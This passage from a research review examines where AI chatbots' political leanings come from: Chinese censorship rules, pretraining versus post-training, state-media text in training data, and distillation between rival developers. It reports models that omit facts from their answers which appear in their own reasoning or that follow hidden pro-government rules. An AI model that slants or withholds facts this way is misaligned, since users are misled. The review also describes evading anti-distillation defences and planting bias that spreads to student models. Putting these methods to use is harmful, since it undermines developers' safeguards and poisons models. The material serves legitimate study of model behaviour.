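Restrictions are easiest to see in the apps. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* reports that DeepSeek's chatbot sometimes deletes its own answers on sensitive subjects. A live filter must have removed the text after the model produced it. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that certain prompts made Ernie Bot suggest a new topic and erase the whole conversation from the user's history. They also mention that users who repeatedly ask blocked questions may have their accounts suspended, which the standard calls for.

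Their main results come from programming interfaces, so they miss these interventions and may understate what people in China experience. Filters might also explain why language made no difference to the three chatbots in *Controlling information in the age of AI*, since a filter that blocks a subject in every language would hide any differences between the answers the model would otherwise give.

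But the restrictions remain when a model is run outside its developer's service. CEIAS cites a study, R1dacted, that ran DeepSeek-R1 from its weights and found censorship in the model as well as the product. Just Security likewise argues that a locally run Chinese model still repeats party positions, such as denying the Tiananmen Square massacre. For its 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers. If it did the same in 2025, the party narratives it found in DeepSeek and Kimi came from the weights too.

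That fits the standard's 90% test of raw output. The law applies only to models offered to the public in China, so a company could in principle release an unrestricted version abroad. But training two versions costs more than training one, and a company that releases the same weights everywhere also exports whatever it trained into them to satisfy Chinese regulators.

Results from other companies' servers are harder to interpret. CEIAS used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own system prompts or run modified versions of the models. CEIAS warns that the same prompt can get a different answer through another route. Its results show what OpenRouter's users might see, but not how much of the answers came from the models' weights.

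Restrictions in the weights may also be lost when someone builds on the model. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) describes a DeepSeek model whose output stated that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Output from a second model, distilled from the first, stated that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

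### What the rules leave alone

None of the 31 risks concerns American taxes, gun laws or campaign finance, so a Chinese developer's model can pass every test in the standard whether it leans left, right or neither way on those issues. DeepSeek's answers resemble those of Western assistants. It gave the second-highest share of purely left-leaning answers in the Washington Post's test, and its scores on Swedish policies correlated with those of American and French models.

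Qwen's reasoning shows a similar division. A China Media Project investigation, summarised by CEIAS, found that Qwen3 wrote itself guidelines before answering. Its guidelines for China included keeping the answer positive and avoiding any criticism, while those for the United States, Kenya and Belgium called for a neutral and objective answer. Alibaba seems to have taught Qwen a separate rule for China, although the model may have picked up part of it from Chinese text.

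The rules therefore appear to override the shared lean mainly on listed subjects, with some spillover into related subjects and sometimes into distant ones. CEIAS mentions a 2025 study that found party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers about culture and tourism. It also cites researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who found that politically sensitive details in a coding request, such as a mention of Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe security flaws by up to 50%. Regulators presumably did not intend this. These effects are erratic, though, and don't push answers about other countries' taxes or welfare in a consistent political direction.

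Chinese rules did not require DeepSeek to remove its left lean on American issues, so Taiwan is a better test of how much a developer can shape a model's political answers. The Chinese state requires a particular position on Taiwan, and all four models in the CEIAS test gave that position at least half the time, even in answers to questions about food.

On a few subjects, the rules may reinforce similarities between Chinese and Western models. The standard's second group of risks is discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief, gender, age and health. Training a model to avoid such content is much like the harmlessness training that American companies do. Researchers suspect that this training moves Western models' answers to the left on some social issues, and the Chinese rules could have the same effect. The standard doesn't name sexual orientation, however, so it is a poor explanation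 for the Chinese models' acceptance of homosexuality in the survey tests.

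## Experiments that separate pretraining from later training

Tests of finished chatbots, Chinese or American, can't show which stage of training produced an answer. Researchers can better separate the stages by testing the same model before and after post-training, or by training an open-weight model further on text they choose.

### One model before and after post-training

The first comparisons suggested that models lean in different directions before and after later training. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at Stanford compared models' answers to American survey questions with those of various social groups. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while models trained on human ratings came closer to liberal, educated, well-paid people. In Rozado's 2024 study, base models likewise scored near the centre on his quizzes, and the finished chatbots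 scored to their left. He warned, though, that the base models often gave incoherent answers, and random answers also score near the centre.

A base model is hard to question because it continues any text in the style of documents that begin that way. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" by predicting a disaster for the American people, but it completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". Given a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, it wrote in the foundation's own voice. After post-training, the model described Medicare for All neutrally and set out arguments on both sides of the abortion question.

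A base model can sound partisan on many issues and still average out near the centre, so its measured lean depends heavily on which sentences the researcher chooses.

Tam also examined the model's internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers. Tam used a weighted sum of these numbers, fitted to 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, that tends to be positive for Republican tweets and negative for Democratic ones. Across the 84 prompts, the sums varied less in the chatbot (standard deviation 0.07) than in the base model (0.235). Tam concludes that post-training keeps partisan patterns out of the answers without removing them from the model, so a user who reveals a political identity might bring them back. That would fit the abortion test in which Grok 3 gave liberals and conservatives opposite answers.

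The change in the text is easier to trust than the change in the numbers. The weights came from the chatbot, and Tam notes that the sum may not measure partisanship in the base model at all. Even in the chatbot, almost every prompt scored slightly Republican, although the answers were balanced.

Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may come from forced-choice tests. That can't be the whole explanation, because IssueBench found a similar lean with ordinary writing requests.

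### What the training text adds

Ceron and colleagues could also examine the training text of OLMo 3, because its developer has published the text used before and after the base model was finished. They asked each version of the model for its stance on 239 policy statements from European voting quizzes, posing each statement 2,160 times with varied wording. They then compared each version's stances on eight policy issues with those in the text from the same stage of training.

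| Stage of training | Documents that take a side | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 6.0% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Last part of pretraining | 4.9% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Example answers | 2.6% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | 2.3% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The first two rows describe the same base model, which already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, though on two of the eight issues its stance was too weak to distinguish from no stance. The example answers expressed a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining text on five issues, including welfare, migration and the environment.

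These correlations do not prove that models copy the politics of their training text. The pretraining collections in the study are so politically similar that OLMo 3's politics would probably also have correlated strongly with another model's training text that OLMo 3 was not trained on. Ceron and colleagues accept that their results show an association and not a cause.

The OLMo 3 results may also explain why Rozado's base models looked centrist. Erratic answers can hide a mild left lean, so post-training could move a model's score to the left by making its answers more consistent, even if the training examples had no political slant. OLMo 3's examples did have a slant, so both the slant and the added consistency may have contributed.

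Khetan and Khetan (2026) compared two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3 in *PoliticsBench*, which put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as surveillance cameras and the minimum wage. Each scenario had four rounds that pushed the model to take a side. Three AI judges rated the answers on ten values, such as egalitarianism and respect for tradition, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

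The study reports a score of 25.7 for what it calls the base version of Qwen and 26.1 for the instruction-tuned version. A second table gives 20.0 and 25.2. Scores varied so much between scenarios that even the larger gap could easily be due to chance.

The "base" version of Qwen was probably also an assistant, so its political similarity to the other version doesn't establish that post-training barely changed Qwen's politics. The "base" version stayed in character for four rounds and then reflected on its performance, which base models can rarely do. The second table also labels it A22B, the name of a model that Alibaba released as an assistant. If it was an assistant, the comparison is between two rounds of post-training and provides little evidence about pretraining.

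The judges gave a deliberately balanced answer +15.5, so a score of 25 is closer to balance than it looks. Grok 4.1 was the only model with an average below zero, at −7.8, but its answers varied too much for this to be reliable evidence of a right lean.

Bladon and Bent's seven pairs remain the best evidence that post-training can change the direction of a stance as well as its strength, but they concern disputes between countries. On domestic policy, results from OLMo 3 suggest that post-training often reinforces an existing lean.

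### Retraining a model on purpose

A developer can train a model directly for a different political lean. Rozado made LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which scored on opposite sides of his quizzes, by further training each on roughly seven million tokens of partisan text, much of it from political magazines and books. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, he argues from such experiments that a left lean isn't inevitable, since relatively cheap fine-tuning can place a model on the left, in the centre or on the right.

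The experiment shows that a developer can reverse a model's quiz scores without a new pretraining run, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would behave as a product. A model that has learned to imitate conservative essays may pick conservative answers in a quiz, while a commercial chatbot also has to help with tax returns, refuse dangerous requests and satisfy users who disagree with it. Ceron and colleagues also cite steering attempts that made models only slightly less left-leaning, so Rozado's results may be near the upper end of what such training achieves.

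In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions censored in China. Perplexity said that human experts had identified about 300 censored topics, and that it had used these to collect about 40,000 prompts in several languages and paired them with factual answers. In Perplexity's own tests of more than 1,000 questions, the new model answered questions that the original had avoided, such as how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. Its scores in mathematics and reasoning stayed about the same.

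Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 on forty thousand examples, very few compared with what the model had learned from before. The retraining probably worked so well because the model already knew most of the relevant facts. Researchers had found that DeepSeek-R1 left sensitive facts out of its answers even when they appeared in its reasoning, so Perplexity mainly had to teach it to include them. That is easier than teaching a model about events that its developer had filtered out of the training text.

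Perplexity evaluated its own product. It chose the test questions to check for censorship, so the results don't show whether the model's views on American taxes or abortion changed. Nothing in the company's description suggests that it tried to change them.

### State media in the training text

The Chinese government can influence the text that OpenAI's and Meta's models learn from, even though it can't write content rules for those companies. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence in six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models* (2026).

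Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection, for long stretches of wording that also appear in official Chinese material. The official material consisted of 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the subject.

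Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer that excluded official sites would still collect most of this material.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorised phrases typical of the official articles. They gave the models the first ten words of each 20-word phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The official wording was therefore very probably in their training text.

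To find out what such text does to a model, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had learned from very little Chinese text. They made three versions:

- one trained on news articles that the government had scripted
- one trained on other state-controlled news about the same topics and from the same period
- one trained on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX

Each version then received the same English-language post-training. The researchers asked 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and had GPT-4o compare the answers with those of a Llama model that had received only the post-training.

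After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less often. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, as did the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

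This is a proper experiment because the researchers chose the text and kept everything else the same. They used the ordinary web pages as a control, which Rozado's partisan models lacked. The control is important because Kamal and colleagues found that even politically neutral text can change a model's scores.

The experiment may still overstate the effect on commercial models. Llama was trained on the scripted articles last, and language models tend to retain recent training text best. In an ordinary pretraining run, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of words. The 80% figure also measures only how often an answer was more favourable, so a slight improvement counts as much as a complete reversal.

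The commercial models nevertheless behaved as expected from the experiment. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects. Larger models showed a bigger difference between the languages than smaller ones from the same company. The pattern was the same with real questions from ChatGPT users and Chinese question-and-answer sites.

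Chinese speakers may write more favourably about their own country regardless of what the state does. To address this possibility, Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked OpenAI's and Anthropic's models about each country in English and in its own language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government. This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. But general patriotism doesn't easily explain it, because people in countries with a free press, such as Norway and Finland, can be patriotic too. The researchers have since repeated parts of the work on newer models and found similar results.

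State media can thus shape a foreign company's model without anyone at the company intending it. The developer's location and choices still matter a great deal. DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of the researchers' prompts, in both English and Chinese.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, looked for state media from many more governments. They searched FineWeb, another open collection of training text, for pages from the outlets' own websites and found 118 million articles. In English, state media's share of pages fell from 0.36% in 2013 to only 0.19% by 2025. But the share of state media pages from outlets that governments control editorially, rather than from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, rose from 39% to 93%. Much of the recent rise happened because independent outlets blocked the programs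 that collect web text.

The 93% depends partly on how the researchers classified outlets. They applied 2025 labels to every year, and by then their database counted the American government's foreign broadcasters as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

State media are much more prominent in some smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. In Chinese they supply only 0.2%. This is consistent with the 1.64% figure for CulturaX, because only 12% of the matching documents there were on state media websites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%.

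Governments can also influence chatbots' answers through retrieval. When Li and colleagues had models consult a country's state media about a territorial dispute, the answers shifted towards that country's claims. English-language outlets, which governments aim at foreigners, had the strongest effect. Even if a company removed official text from its training data, that text could therefore still affect answers through web search.

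### Does training for truth move models to the left?

Some left-leaning answers may have no political cause. If the evidence supports one party's claim about climate change, a model that becomes more accurate will agree with that party more often.

Fulay's team had found that reward models trained on human judgements favoured left-leaning statements. In 2024 the team trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using factual questions with little political content. These models also scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. The difference was largest on subjects such as climate, energy and labour unions, and was small or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

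Accuracy is a plausible explanation for factual claims, but less so for many of the statements the team used. Khetan and Khetan quote one: "LGBTQ+ individuals should have the same rights and protections as any other citizen". Most people in many countries would agree, but no fact makes this statement true in the way that a fact makes a claim about vaccines true. A model trained on facts might favour it because it sounds like sources the model associates with accuracy, such as encyclopedias and public institutions.

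The lean could also come from pretraining, since Christian and colleagues showed that reward models keep some of their base model's values. Training on facts may then bring out an existing preference, much as post-training strengthened OLMo 3's stances. To separate these explanations, researchers could build reward models from several base models with different leans and train them all on the same facts. If truth itself caused the lean, all the models should move left from wherever they started.

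Hagendorff objects that the usual aims of training, not just truthfulness, favour the left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) supports this by comparing those aims with traits typically associated with the left and the right.

If "inevitability" means that no developer could avoid a left lean, RightwingGPT is a counterexample. The claim is more defensible if it means that avoiding one requires making the model less harmless or less honest. That may be true of only some subjects. A model would have to become less honest to deny that the climate is warming, but not to support lower taxes. To test the claim, researchers would need to check whether models trained to lean right also make more factual errors or give more harmful answers, which RightwingGPT's quiz scores don't measure.

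### How far a change spreads

A few thousand documents can clearly change a model's answers on the subjects they cover. Their effect on other subjects is less certain, and the experimental results seem to conflict. Li and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which a small set of ideologically slanted example answers shifted a model's positions across topics. Ceron and colleagues mention an experiment in which changing a model's lean in one language also changed it in others. In Waight and colleagues' tests, Llama became more favourable to China in Japanese and Korean as well as Chinese, and to a lesser extent in English.

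Chinese developers have trained models to give China's official position on Taiwan without shifting the models' answers about American taxes to the left or right.

Both results make sense if a change spreads along connections the model has already learned. Americans who write against gun control often write against higher taxes too, so a model that learns to argue one position can often predict the other. A writer's position on Taiwan is a much weaker clue to the tax rate they prefer. This explanation is only a guess, but it would also account for the official Chinese phrases that CEIAS found in answers about human rights in other countries.

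If partisan training spreads so easily, it is puzzling that Grok without its public prompt still answered much like ChatGPT in mid-2025. xAI may have used very little partisan text by then, or it may have used a fair amount and diluted it. A commercial chatbot learns from many ordinary examples and ratings, which could pull its answers back towards those of its rivals. Researchers could test the dilution explanation on OLMo 3, where only about 2.6% of the example answers take a political side. They could replace those with right-leaning ones, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how much of the original lean returned.

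## Training on rivals' outputs as a cause of similarity

Similar web text or similar post-training could make separately built assistants resemble one another. The assistants may also have learned directly from each other's answers, because a developer can use a rival's model to write training examples for its own.

### Two routes from one chatbot to another

Developers can deliberately train one model on the outputs of another, which is called *distillation*. A developer sends many prompts to a "teacher" model, saves the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's answers, which passes on the teacher's judgement as well as its wording.

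Developers can also train on rivals' outputs by accident. People post chatbot answers on forums, blogs and news sites, and developers collect those pages for pretraining, so a base model may have learned from rivals' chatbots.

Either route can make one company's choices look like a property of the web. In the invented example, suppose A's score on the wealth tax came from its rating manual, and B and C learned from A's answers. The shared component on that issue would then be A's developer effect.

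Copying also reduces the number of separate cases in a comparison. Suppose training moves ten models to the left, and copying creates a correlation of *r* between any two of those movements. A standard formula gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative about the average movement:

effective number = 10 / (1 + 9 × *r*)

With *r* at 0.5, ten models are worth only about 1.8.

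### What companies have admitted and what others allege

The best-known admission concerns Grok. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models and that AI companies generally distil one another's models, TechRound reports. He later said it was standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own. His testimony doesn't establish which versions of Grok were involved, how much data xAI used or whether any of it was political. If some was, it would have passed on to Grok part of the political lean that Musk wanted to remove.

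The claims about Chinese companies are accusations. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Accused company | Alleged exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording sensitive questions |
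| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic says that internet addresses, account data and reports from industry partners let it identify the companies with high confidence, but its post doesn't include the underlying records. Anthropic also uses the accusations to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. Babu reported for Reuters that the three companies didn't immediately respond to requests for comment (*3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*).

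DeepSeek's alleged campaign was the smallest but the most relevant to politics. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers as a reward model would and write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. If so, DeepSeek used an American model to help meet Chinese content rules, which would mean that a developer can use a rival's outputs to make its own model less like the rival's.

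OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to a memo described by Taipei Times (2026). In June, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using almost 25,000 accounts to extract responses from Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Google and xAI have made similar complaints about Chinese companies, according to congressional testimony by Yusuf Mahmood. Musk has admitted that xAI has used distillation itself.

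The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in September. Their joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The US government competes with China, but the advisory adds details that outsiders can compare with the models' behaviour. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, the agencies allege that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and from Anthropic's Claude Fable for Kimi K3.

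Most of these campaigns allegedly targeted coding and reasoning, which involve few political opinions. DeepSeek allegedly targeted a broader range of capabilities, including writing and question answering, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

### Wrong names and borrowed styles

In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong company when asked who made them. Five named OpenAI, four named Anthropic, and four named DeepSeek, with some naming more than one company.

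A chatbot's giving the wrong name or maker for itself is weak evidence of distillation. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists a case in which Google's Gemini-Pro, asked in Chinese, answered that it was Baidu's Wenxin. Google is unlikely to have distilled Baidu's model, so Gemini-Pro more likely learned this answer from Chinese web text. Baidu's Ernie, one of the 11 models in *Just Ask*, said its maker was "OpenCore AI", which looks made up.

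A model that gives its correct name may still have been trained on a rival's outputs. Microsoft explicitly designed its Phi-4 model for distillation from GPT, yet Phi-4 didn't get the highest score on a test for confused identity in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025). The researchers suspect that its developers had cleaned the data on identity. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic correctly named their model family in all but six of 320 trials. Developers can easily train a model to give its correct name, but this wouldn't remove anything else it had copied.

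A rival's writing style is harder to remove from training data. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 laboratories write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They gave other models one text at a time and asked which model had written it. The three best judges, two Claude models and a Gemini model, identified the correct laboratory for at least about 98% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These judges attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by Grok 4.7, MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.8 Max to GPT.

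A judge that doesn't recognise a new model may guess a famous one. Two of the three judges had already attributed most of Kimi K2's texts to Claude, although the American agencies named GPT-4o as its source. Desai and colleagues therefore also checked which features the judges cited. In texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the judges found Claude's dry wit, and some also found its habit of ending with a return to the opening. These features were much rarer in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shifts. These findings support the accusation about Kimi K3 without relying on Anthropic's account records.

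The number of exchanges a company collected from Claude is a poor guide to whether its models write like Claude. Anthropic accuses MiniMax and Alibaba of collecting far more than Moonshot did, but MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.8 Max write more like GPT. The companies may have trained other models on the exchanges, or the exchanges may have been mostly code, which would teach a model little about how Claude writes prose.

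### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known study of similarity between developers' models is by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as one for a metaphor about time, and had 25 models answer each request 50 times. They converted every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists using cosine similarity:

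similarity of *a* and *b* = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96.

The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's models and 0.81 with GPT-4o, so its answers were about as similar to an American model's as to another Chinese model's. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also used some of the same phrases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases.

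Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with those of random pairs of answers, which mostly had different subjects and scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this is a very low baseline, because two answers about time will share vocabulary even if their ideas differ. When they compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear how much of that similarity is peculiar to chatbots.

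Models that give similar answers can still be told apart. In *Forty Questions* (2026), models often gave the same one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color", but forty answers were enough, 92.5% of the time, to identify which of 94 models had given them.

The Hivemind study is also only indirect evidence about politics. Its requests were mostly creative or practical, and essays for and against a wealth tax may score as highly similar because they discuss the same things. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and text written by other models as possible causes of the similarity, but leave the question open.

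### Can a lean pass through unrelated text?

Even if DeepSeek or Moonshot copied mostly code and reasoning from Claude, their models might also have picked up its political lean. Research on *subliminal learning* suggests that this can happen, but mainly between models that share a starting point.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love cats and then had it write sequences of numbers. Another model trained on those numbers sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal, although the sequences contained no reference to cats. Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the two models to share a base model. They explain mathematically that when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs also moves its weights towards the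 other's. The imitating model can therefore pick up traits unrelated to those outputs. A model that starts from different weights may respond differently to the same training.

Later experiments mostly support this limit, although it isn't absolute. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two student models, one Qwen and one Llama, on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student in only a few percent. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the hidden trait was skill at counting letters. It passed to a student built on the same base model, but a student built on another company's model scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control at 9.3%.

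*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether teacher and student need a shared base model, and it used many small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, typically by 35 percentage points. When they came from two different model families, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points. A shared base model therefore isn't necessary, but without one the effect is rarer and much weaker.

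Ordinary prose can transmit more between models than numbers can. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through text, even though researchers had filtered out open references to those preferences. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that such a preference can leave traces in a text's vocabulary, so a student model from any family may be able to learn it.

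Any model can learn to repeat opinions stated openly in another model's outputs, without hidden signals. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), researchers deliberately gave a teacher model a bias that appeared in 69.4% of its relevant answers. A student model trained on its outputs showed the bias in 76.9%.

These experiments used planted biases, favourite animals and letter counting, so applying them to political lean is an extrapolation. They suggest that training a rival model on Claude's code would change its political lean little, while training it on Claude's essays and advice could change it a great deal.

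### What each explanation predicts

Shared web text, shared rating norms and copying can all produce the same left-leaning answer. They differ in when the similarity should appear:

| Explanation | Base models | Models from before chatbots were common | Issues on which assistants disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared web text | Already lean the same way | Lean the same way | Text differs by language, or one developer changed its model |
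| Shared rating norms | Lean less or not at all | Lean appears after training on ratings | Companies gave their raters different rules |
| Copying | Lean only if chatbot text was in their training data | Resemble one another less | A student shares its teacher's unusual stances |

Researchers have partly tested the prediction about base models. OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as its later versions, which suggests that the lean comes from web text rather than rating norms. But OLMo 3 dates from after chatbots became common, so chatbots may have written some of its web text. The text is public, so researchers could test this by removing the pages that chatbots probably wrote and training a small model on the rest.

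The closest evidence on models from before chatbots were common is the survey comparison that Santurkar and colleagues published in early 2023, months after ChatGPT's release. The models they tested can't have learned much from chatbots, yet those trained on human ratings already gave more liberal answers than base models did. This suggests that the liberal lean is more likely to have come from rating norms than from copying, but it doesn't show whether copying later made different companies' models more alike. Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, is less useful here because its training text excluded modern human writing as well as chatbot writing.

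Questions on which assistants disagree could provide the sharpest test of whether one model has copied another. Suppose most models score +0.5 on both rent control and nuclear power, while one teacher scores +0.5 and −0.3. A student could have learned the rent control stance anywhere, but if it also scores −0.3 on nuclear power, it has probably copied the teacher. If the American agencies are right about which models' outputs Kimi was trained on, Kimi K3's political answers should have moved from GPT's pattern towards Claude's. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

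Without that test, copying is a plausible reason for some of the similarity between Chinese and American assistants, such as the high correlation between DeepSeek's scores and Western models' in the Swedish test. It explains less convincingly what OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models have in common, because heavy copying seems to have left Claude's style in Kimi K3, yet judges can tell those three companies' texts apart almost perfectly.

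A chatbot that was probably trained on a rival's outputs can still differ from it politically. Judges attributed most of Grok 4.7's texts to GPT, but with web search on, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended opposite parties in the American elections. Grok's search results or hidden instructions may account for much of that difference.
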